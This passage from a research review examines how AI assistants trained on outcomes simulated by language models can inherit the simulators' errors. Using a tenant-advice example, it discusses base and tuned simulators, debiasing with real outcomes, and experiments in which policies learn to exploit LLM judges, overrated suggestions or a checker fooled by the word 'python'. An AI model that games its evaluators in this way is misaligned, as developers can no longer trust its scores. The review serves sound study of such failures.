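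All the scores were low, and the best average among the main open models on this kind of task was 33 out of 100. On 63 of the tasks, answering with the national average for every group would have scored 46. Plečko and colleagues say every model's score would fall to about zero if measured against this rule. On 11 tasks where GPT-4.1 had scored zero, it scored zero again with web search.

If models have so little information about how diabetes or home ownership varies across the population, they probably have even less about what happens to tenants who withhold rent, a group for which the benchmark includes no comparable national survey. Switching to the base model would not supply the missing information.

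### Choosing among three simulators

The base model has the same pretraining as the assistant, so it can only remove errors that post-training added. A simple model shows how much this might help. Suppose the assistant's error in valuing a plan has one part from pretraining and an independent part from post-training, which accounts for a share h of the variance. The correlation between the assistant's errors and its base model's errors is then

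√(1 − h).

If post-training causes 20% of the variance (h = 20%), the correlation is 0.89. Even if it causes half, the correlation is 0.71. Using the assistant's own model as the simulator gives a correlation of 1, apart from random variation between runs.

Post-training also corrects some errors. If raters taught the assistant that the rules on withholding rent differ from state to state, the base model may still simulate consequences as if the rules were the same everywhere. It would then predict bad outcomes for good advice, and the developer would be training the assistant to unlearn the correction.

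| Source of error | Same tuned model | Its base version | Tuned model from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief from the assistant's pretraining | Stays | Stays | Goes only if the other model learned better |
| Optimism from the assistant's post-training | Stays | Goes | May go, but the other model may have its own |
| Error that post-training had corrected | Absent | May return | Depends on the other model |
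| Too little variety in the stories | Stays | Mostly goes | Usually stays |
| Unusable answers | Rare | Can be common | Rare |

Of the three choices, only a model from a different family can avoid a false belief that the assistant learned in pretraining. But in the earlier comparisons, errors were nearly as correlated between families as within them, so the developer has to test each candidate on the assistant's mistakes. If the developer supplies the local eviction rules, a tuned model is more likely than a base model to use them as instructed.

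The base model may be more useful for checking the tuned model than for replacing it. The developer can run both on the same cases and estimate the chance of each outcome from each model. If the tuned model gives repairs a 70% chance and the base model gives them 50%, post-training or the method of questioning has shifted the forecast, and a sample of real cases can show which figure is closer to the actual rate. Agreement between the models is only weak evidence that the forecast is right, because both would be wrong if their pretraining text was misleading.

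This is easier for the companies that make the models. As Grief-Albert and colleagues note, frontier developers don't release their base models, so outsiders can't check whether the differences found in small models persist in the largest ones. Microsoft also withheld the base version of its small Phi-4 model, citing safety concerns.

### Getting a forecast from a base model

A base model doesn't reliably answer questions, so the developer has to write the start of a document and let the model continue it. Grief-Albert and colleagues used a transcript of an interviewer questioning a participant, and gave the participant's politics or income in an earlier exchange.

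For the tenant, the document could be a charity's case notes, a court record or a post on a renters' forum. The choice will probably affect the forecast, because each kind of document has its own typical endings. Court records leave out disputes that the parties settled privately, and people may be more likely to post about how they got their boiler fixed than about how they gave up. A base model can be free of the raters' preferences and still be too hopeful or too gloomy, because it predicts how such a document would continue rather than what would happen. Writing each case as several kinds of document and comparing the forecasts with known outcomes would reveal the effect.

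Discarding unusable answers can itself create bias. Suppose half of a base model's stories would end in a repair and half in an eviction, but the eviction stories run longer and more often hit the length limit. If 80% of the repair stories and 40% of the eviction stories are usable, repair stories make up 67% of the usable set. The developer should at least check whether the discarded stories were heading towards worse endings.

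Hu and colleagues gave the model a fixed list of outcomes and compared the probabilities of the answer letters, which rules out unusable answers. The order of the options can affect the result, so Plečko and colleagues averaged the probabilities over every possible order, or over 120 random orders if there were more than that. The method covers only outcomes that the developer listed, and it does not explain why one of them occurred.

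### Training a simulator on records of outcomes

A developer could fine-tune a base model on cases with known results instead of relying on pretraining text. Zhou, Sun and colleagues did something similar for human behaviour in general in *ODYSSIM* (2026). They trained Qwen3 base models on 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets, choosing base models because they expected tuned ones to be too agreeable and uniform. Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on an index of 23 tasks from 26.9 to 41.1.

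That improvement shows the value of the data, but not that a base model was the right place to start. Chiron suggests that a base model may not be essential, since Ye and colleagues started from a tuned model and still obtained varied responses and the smallest errors in effect size. Hu and colleagues also tested *Centaur*, a Llama base model that other researchers had fine-tuned on laboratory experiments. It did better than the plain base model, and its responses stayed varied on questions that divide people, but it scored 8.5 overall, compared with 16.6 for Meta's ordinary tuned version.

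How the developer presents the records seems to matter. Plečko and colleagues took 2,500 people from each of two health surveys, had a language model write a short story about each person, and fine-tuned two small instruction-tuned models on the stories. The models didn't reliably learn the underlying rates. Some scores rose and others fell to zero. When the researchers asked directly for probabilities in groups defined by several characteristics, neither model improved on any of the 33 tasks for either survey.

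Ye and colleagues used a different method. Published experiments usually report averages and spreads, not each participant's answers, so they took answers generated by language models and edited them until their averages and spreads matched the published ones. Simulated participants in a group all had the same prompt but could have different answers, so the model trained on them learned the range of responses to one situation. If a charity reported that 60 of 200 tenants got their repairs, a developer could write 200 records with the same description of the tenants' situation and have 60 of them end in a repair. The shared prompt may explain why this method worked better than individual stories, but the two studies also differ in their models, tasks and amount of data.

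The description must not reveal the outcome. Many of the conversations Zhou and colleagues used had no description of the speakers, so the researchers had a model write one from the first 60% of each conversation, to keep it from foreshadowing the rest. Whoever writes a tenant's case notes should take the same care, because someone who already knows about the eviction may describe the landlord as hostile from the start.

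A simulator trained on accurate records can still mispredict the effects of advice. Suppose half of all landlords are hostile, and that withholding rent leads to eviction in 60% of cases with a hostile landlord and 20% with a friendly one. If every tenant withheld rent, 40% would be evicted. But if tenants mostly withhold rent after a quarrel, 80% of the tenants who do so might have hostile landlords, and 52% of them would be evicted. A simulator trained on records of these cases would overestimate the risk of eviction from advising tenants in general to withhold rent.

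Plečko and colleagues use a theorem from causal inference to make the general point that, without further assumptions, knowing what usually accompanies an action doesn't determine what the action would cause. Recording the landlord's earlier behaviour would help in the tenant's case. Chiron's training experiments largely avoid the problem if they assigned participants to groups at random, but a developer can't randomly assign tenants to withhold rent.

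Fine-tuning can also bring back the tendency to produce what a rater prefers. After the initial training, Zhou and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with a language model as judge for some tasks, and found that their simulators learned to exploit the judge, raising their scores without making the behaviour more realistic. Automatic detectors reduced the problem. When a case has a recorded outcome, the developer can score the simulator's forecast against it instead of using a judge.

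## What happens when policies are trained on simulated outcomes

Training on simulated outcomes moves an assistant towards whatever the simulator overrates, whereas a fixed assistant runs into the simulator's mistakes only by accident. A few experiments have trained a policy on a language model's predictions and then measured real results. They used an artificial shop, machine learning competitions and the design of small language models, where researchers can measure real results fairly quickly. None of them involved housing or health.

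### A shop with the facts on file

The shop experiment by Liang and colleagues comes closest to covering the whole loop of assistant, user, simulator and outcome. The table gives the results for a Llama-2-7B chatbot after PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. True utility runs from −1 for an unsuitable product to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

| Training signal | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
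|---|---|---|
| Ratings straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after outcomes simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Ratings after outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The 0.06 difference between the two simulators could be chance, since the reported margins are 0.025 and 0.041. Even if it isn't, it is a poor estimate of the harm from using the same model as chatbot and simulator, because the chatbot's own model is a tenth the size of the other simulator and both are from the Llama family.

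People also did better with a chatbot trained on simulated outcomes. In the study with 200 participants, half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. The second group had an average true utility of 0.43, against −0.16 for the first, and a regret rate of 23%, against 64%. The two groups had rated their chatbots almost equally straight after the conversation, so a developer relying on those ratings would have missed the difference in outcomes. None of the participants used a chatbot trained on outcomes that its own model had simulated.

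How far these results extend depends on which facts the simulator had. The paper includes the prompts for the customer's choice and rating, but not the prompt for the outcome. That prompt probably included the product table. Without the table, the simulator could only have guessed whether a television had 8K resolution, and training on those guesses would have done little to make the chatbot truthful.

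With the table, simulating a purchase means looking up one feature, so the assistant and the simulator could hardly share a false belief. The 0.12 therefore shows only that a model can help train itself when it has a list of the relevant facts.

Training in the shop also affected the chatbots' answers to unrelated questions. On one test of spotting made-up answers, accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.50 after training on immediate ratings, but was 0.58 after training on simulated outcomes. Training on immediate ratings seems to have made the model less truthful in general, while training on simulated outcomes did not.

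### An agent scored by a copy of its own model

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) gave a shared model a harder prediction task. Their method, World Model RL, trains agents to write programs for machine learning competitions on Kaggle. Running one program can take up to 20 minutes on its own graphics processor, so the method replaces most runs with predictions.

The simulator is a frozen copy of the model that the agent started from. It reads the task and the agent's code, then answers eight separate prompts about possible problems, such as missing files, excessive running time or a weak solution. The system combines the answers into a score from 0 to 1. The researchers used the same model for both roles so that the agent couldn't improve by learning from a stronger model.

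They describe the predicted score as

predicted score = r + b + ξ,

where r is the score the program would really get, b is the simulator's consistent error on that program, and ξ is random error that averages zero. They then prove a limit on how far the trained agent can fall short of the best achievable average score:

shortfall ≤ Δ·(1 − γμ/4)^T + 32M²B²/μ + 4LγV/μ.

Here Δ is the shortfall before training, T is the number of updates, γ is their size, B is the largest consistent error, and V is the variance of the updates, which includes the effect of random error. M, L and μ are constants that describe the learning problem. The first term shrinks as training continues, and smaller updates reduce the third. The middle term, called the *bias floor*, contains neither T nor γ, so the developer can't remove it by training for longer or using smaller updates. Halving B cuts the bias floor to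 a quarter of its size.

The formula gives an upper limit, and real training may do better. The agent makes eight attempts at each task, and the update favours attempts that score above the group's average. If the simulator adds 0.2 to all eight scores, the bias cancels, as it does when a judge compares two pieces of advice. Only differences in bias within the group affect the agent.

This simulator's bias probably differs within a group, because it is prompted to be lenient. The prompt includes the instruction "DEFAULT TO PASS" and a statement that wrongly failing a working program is worse than missing an error. Programs that would crash therefore benefit more from this leniency than programs that would run.

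To correct such errors, Yang and colleagues run about 10% of the groups for real. These *real-outcome anchors* have two uses:

- **Debiasing.** The researchers fit a curve from predicted scores to real ones. If programs with a predicted score of 0.8 really average 0.5, the curve changes 0.8 to 0.5. The first fit needs 200 pairs of scores, and the system repeats it after every 64 new pairs.
- **Denoising.** The groups with real scores get more weight in the update, up to four times as much as the others. The weight rises when the corrected predictions are still far from the real scores.

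The next table shows each agent's average percentile among human competitors in 14 competitions that it had not trained on. The agents have 4 billion and 9 billion parameters.

| Training | 4B agent | 9B agent | Processor hours (4B / 9B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 9.6 | – |
| Simulated scores only | 12.9 | 16.1 | 269 / 330 |
| Simulated scores and anchors, uncorrected | 13.5 | 16.8 | – |
| With denoising | 14.9 | 18.0 | – |
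| With debiasing | 15.7 | 19.4 | – |
| With both corrections | 16.4 | 21.6 | 286 / 349 |
| Real scores only | 15.2 | 18.8 | 883 / 1,174 |

For both agents, training on simulated scores alone produced 71% of the improvement that training on real scores did. On a second set of tasks, the figures were 70% for the smaller agent and 56% for the larger one. As with the imagined Diplomacy games, the policy still learned a lot from an imperfect simulator, perhaps partly because spotting a missing file is much easier than writing a good program.

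Adding real scores without corrections improved the agents by less than a point, presumably because there were more simulated scores than real ones. Debiasing helped more than denoising.

Agents trained with both corrections beat those trained entirely on real scores, which is surprising because the theory predicts only that they should catch up. When all eight programs crash, their real scores are equal and the agent learns nothing, but simulated scores may still distinguish a program that nearly works from one that is far from working. The difference could also be luck, since the test had only 14 competitions and the eight attempts at each seem to come from a single training run.

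Yang and colleagues didn't try a simulator from another model family, so their experiment can't show how much harm came from using the same model for both roles. Training on simulated scores alone produced a gain 29% smaller than training on real scores did. That shortfall includes any harm from shared errors, but also the effect of mistakes that any small model would make about a complicated program.

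### What a corrected score can't fix

The debiasing curve is *monotone*, so it can remove a general bias towards predicting success, but it can't rank a plan above one that the simulator scored higher. It also gives the same corrected score to all plans with the same predicted score, whatever they recommend.

Suppose a simulator gives withholding rent a score of 0.7, although it works for only 20% of tenants. Every other plan really succeeds at its predicted rate, including complaining to the council, at 0.6. If withholding rent makes up a share s of the plans scored at 0.7, the real success rate of that whole group is

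0.7 − 0.5s.

With s at 10%, the group's real success rate is 65%. The curve changes 0.7 to 0.65, and withholding rent still ranks above complaining to the council. Training then makes the assistant recommend withholding rent more often, so s rises. Once s reaches 20%, the group's success rate is 60% and the two plans tie. If s rises further, only a downward slope would fit the results, but the curve must not slope downwards, so it gives both scores the same value.

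The anchors then stop the assistant from giving the bad advice more often, but they don't teach it that complaining to the council is better. The correction also leaves good plans that deserved their 0.7 scoring no higher than plans at 0.6, so the assistant can't learn to prefer them.

Yang and colleagues prove that debiasing shrinks the bias floor towards zero. Their proof assumes that the simulator's bias depends only on a plan's real score, and that the simulator never gives better plans lower scores on average. The proof therefore doesn't cover the shared misconception about rent, which violates these assumptions. Denoising gives some protection because it raises the weight of real scores when predictions stay wrong. If one group in eight has real scores and the maximum weight of four, it supplies 36% of the total weight (4/11).

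A developer could instead fit a separate curve for each kind of plan. This could reverse the ranking, but the developer would need enough real outcomes for each kind.

### When training seeks out the simulator's mistakes

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* that a simulator unrelated to the policy can also mislead it. They trained Qwen3.8-27B to suggest changes to how developers train small language models. Testing a suggestion means training a model with it, which can take 45 hours of processor time, so they had GPT-6 Sol predict the results instead, with records of 100 real experiments in its prompt.

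In one version of the experiment, those records never changed. The simulator identified the better of two suggestions 72% of the time after 16 steps of policy training, but only 37% of the time after 128 steps, which is worse than guessing. The simulator stayed the same, but training had made the policy produce more suggestions that the simulator rated highly, including many that it overrated. Among the later suggestions, a high rating was therefore more likely to reflect a simulator error than a good suggestion.

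For example, the simulator predicted that one change to a training method would produce a gain of between 0.7 and 1.25 on the researchers' scale, but the real result was a loss of 1.46. By step 64, that change made up 79% of the policy's suggestions for one family of models, up from 30%.

In the main version, Lin and colleagues paused training three times, tested some of the policy's highest-rated suggestions in real experiments, and added the results to the simulator's prompt. The simulator's accuracy then stayed between 61% and 69%, and the share of the harmful change fell to 8% after the first pause. The table compares several ways of using real experiments. Gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte, a measure of how well the resulting language model predicts text.

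| Source of suggestions | Real experiments used | Average real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | −7.94 |
| GPT-6 Sol, the simulator's model | 0 | 6.51 |
| Trained, with random checks of its own suggestions | 200 | 10.84 |
| Trained, with 100 extra records from the start | 200 | 14.76 |
| Trained, with checks of its top-rated suggestions | 200 | 17.06 |

The policy made better suggestions than the model that scored it. Checking top-rated suggestions worked best, probably because training was about to reinforce them. Oddly, random checks did worse than the extra records from the start. Lin and colleagues suggest that random checks can miss the overrated suggestions or add misleading records, but variation between training runs may also have contributed.

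Adding records of real plans and their results to the simulator's prompt can correct how it ranks plans. A monotone curve can't do this because it receives only the scores and keeps them in the same order. For example, if the prompt for the tenant's simulator included the fact that eight of the last ten tenants who withheld rent had received eviction notices, the simulator could rank withholding rent below complaining to the council. A developer would still need a random sample of plans to measure the simulator's average bias, since the bias looks larger than it is among top-rated plans.

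The study shows that choosing a simulator from another company is not enough to keep a policy from being misled. Because it used only one simulator model, it can't show whether a Qwen simulator would have misled the Qwen policy sooner.

### Training with different simulated users

The choice of simulated user also affects what an assistant learns. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one Qwen2.5-3B assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulated user was Qwen2.5-14B prompted to play a person. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages real people had sent to ChatGPT. Language models judged the conversations.

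The researchers then tested the assistants with simulated users and with 283 people. These participants worked on blog posts, stories or personal statements and compared two assistants' replies at each turn.

| Assistant | Score with the role-playing user | Score with the fine-tuned user | How often people preferred it to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
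| Trained with the role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user by 20 points, but people liked the trained assistant no better than the untrained one. The role-playing user also gave both trained assistants almost the same score, although people preferred the second to the first 57.3% of the time. The fine-tuned user's scores did reflect this difference. Testing a policy with a simulator it wasn't trained with can therefore find some of these failures with little extra work, but it won't find an error that both simulators share.

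A larger role-playing model didn't help significantly, but a larger fine-tuned model did. Data from real people seems to have mattered more than general ability. The study doesn't show whether it matters which model family the simulated users come from, because they and the assistant were all Qwen models. It also measured what people preferred, not what happened to them afterwards.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* comes closer to varying where the reward comes from. A Qwen2.5-1.5B assistant talked to simulated users built on Google's Gemma 3, and the reward came either from a larger Qwen judge or from the Gemma user's own ratings. The outcome measure was the percentage of requirements that the assistant's replies met on a set of real users' tasks, which was 28.8% before training.

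| Simulated user | Reward from the Qwen judge | Reward from the Gemma user |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted to play a person | 39.8% | 40.5% |
| Trained on real conversations and ratings | 41.1% | 41.4% |

Rewards from the assistant's own model family worked about as well as rewards from outside it, given that repeated tests of one assistant varied by up to one point. However, the Qwen judge had 14 billion parameters and the Gemma user had 4 billion, so the judge's larger size could have hidden some harm from sharing a family. Google's Gemini did the final marking and had also written the ratings that the second simulated user learned from, so it may have favoured assistants trained to meet similar standards.

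### Random errors, tempting errors and the model's own errors

More studies have examined training with faulty checks of mathematics and code. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of such checks and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

Random errors mostly slow learning. If a checker wrongly approves a share f of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share m of right ones, the training signal is proportional to

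J = 1 − f − m.

When both error rates are 20%, J is 0.6 and the policy learns more slowly but in the right direction. At J = 0 it learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. A simulator that ranks only 37% of pairs correctly has a J of −0.26 if its errors are equally common in both directions. In one study from the review, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards.

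Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are far more harmful. When a checker approved any wrong answer containing the word "python", the policy's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

Another experiment in the review is closer to the case where an assistant and its simulator share a false belief. Researchers put a model's own wrong answers into an answer key and then trained the model with it. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. A standard correction for random errors failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

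These losses were gradual, perhaps because each wrong answer applied to only one question. A false belief about a plan can do more damage. An assistant that wrongly treats rent withholding as safe everywhere can recommend it to every tenant with a broken boiler, and a simulator with the same belief will reward it each time, so the belief works much like the word "python".

If so, anchors in 10% of cases may be too few. In the study with trigger words, using a correct checker at every tenth training step delayed the harm in milder cases, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step. In another study, researchers obtained correct answers for 20% of the problems. This prevented a collapse when they chose the problems carefully but not when they chose them at random, which fits the results of Lin and colleagues.

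Gupta and Joshi also found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Yang, Lin, Suh and their colleagues trained Qwen models too. This matters because Qwen models can improve even when the reward is meaningless. In one study, random rewards raised the math score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that Qwen's pretraining included the test questions.

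An improvement after training is therefore weak evidence that a simulator was accurate. Comparing several sources of reward, as Yang and colleagues did, gives better evidence. Adding an agent trained on random scores would show how much of the 5.6-point gain from simulated scores depended on accurate predictions.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained the same policy separately with two equally accurate simulators, one from the policy's own model family and one from another, and compared the real outcomes. It is therefore unknown how much a shared origin worsens those outcomes.

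The Kaggle tasks would be a good place to start, because running the code can check a model's predictions about which methods work. Researchers could train a Qwen agent once with a Qwen simulator and once with a Gemma simulator. Both simulators would get the same information and be equally accurate on the agent's early programs. The researchers should match accuracy by choosing models of suitable sizes, rather than by adding random mistakes to the better simulator. Random mistakes do less harm in training, so that simulator would keep an unfair advantage.

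Before training, the researchers would record how many of the agent's misjudgements each simulator repeats. If shared beliefs are harmful, the agent trained with a simulator from its own family should later do worse on tasks where the two had made the same mistake. If it does worse on all tasks equally, another cause is more likely, such as a preference for familiar-looking code. Repeating the experiment with a Gemma agent would separate the effect of a shared family from the effect of one simulator being better overall.

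The effect may be small. In the error-correlation comparisons described earlier, a checker from the same family as a model missed at most about five percentage points more of the model's errors than a checker from another family. To detect a three-point difference between two success rates near 50%, researchers would need about 4,400 real outcomes per agent and several training runs, whereas Yang and colleagues had 112 attempts per agent in their main test.

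To study advice, researchers could stock the shop with real products. The chatbot and the simulator would have to rely on what they learned about each television in training, and researchers would check their answers against the manufacturer's specifications. Both models could then make the same mistake about a product, and customers' imaginary purchases would show how much money the mistake would have lost them.
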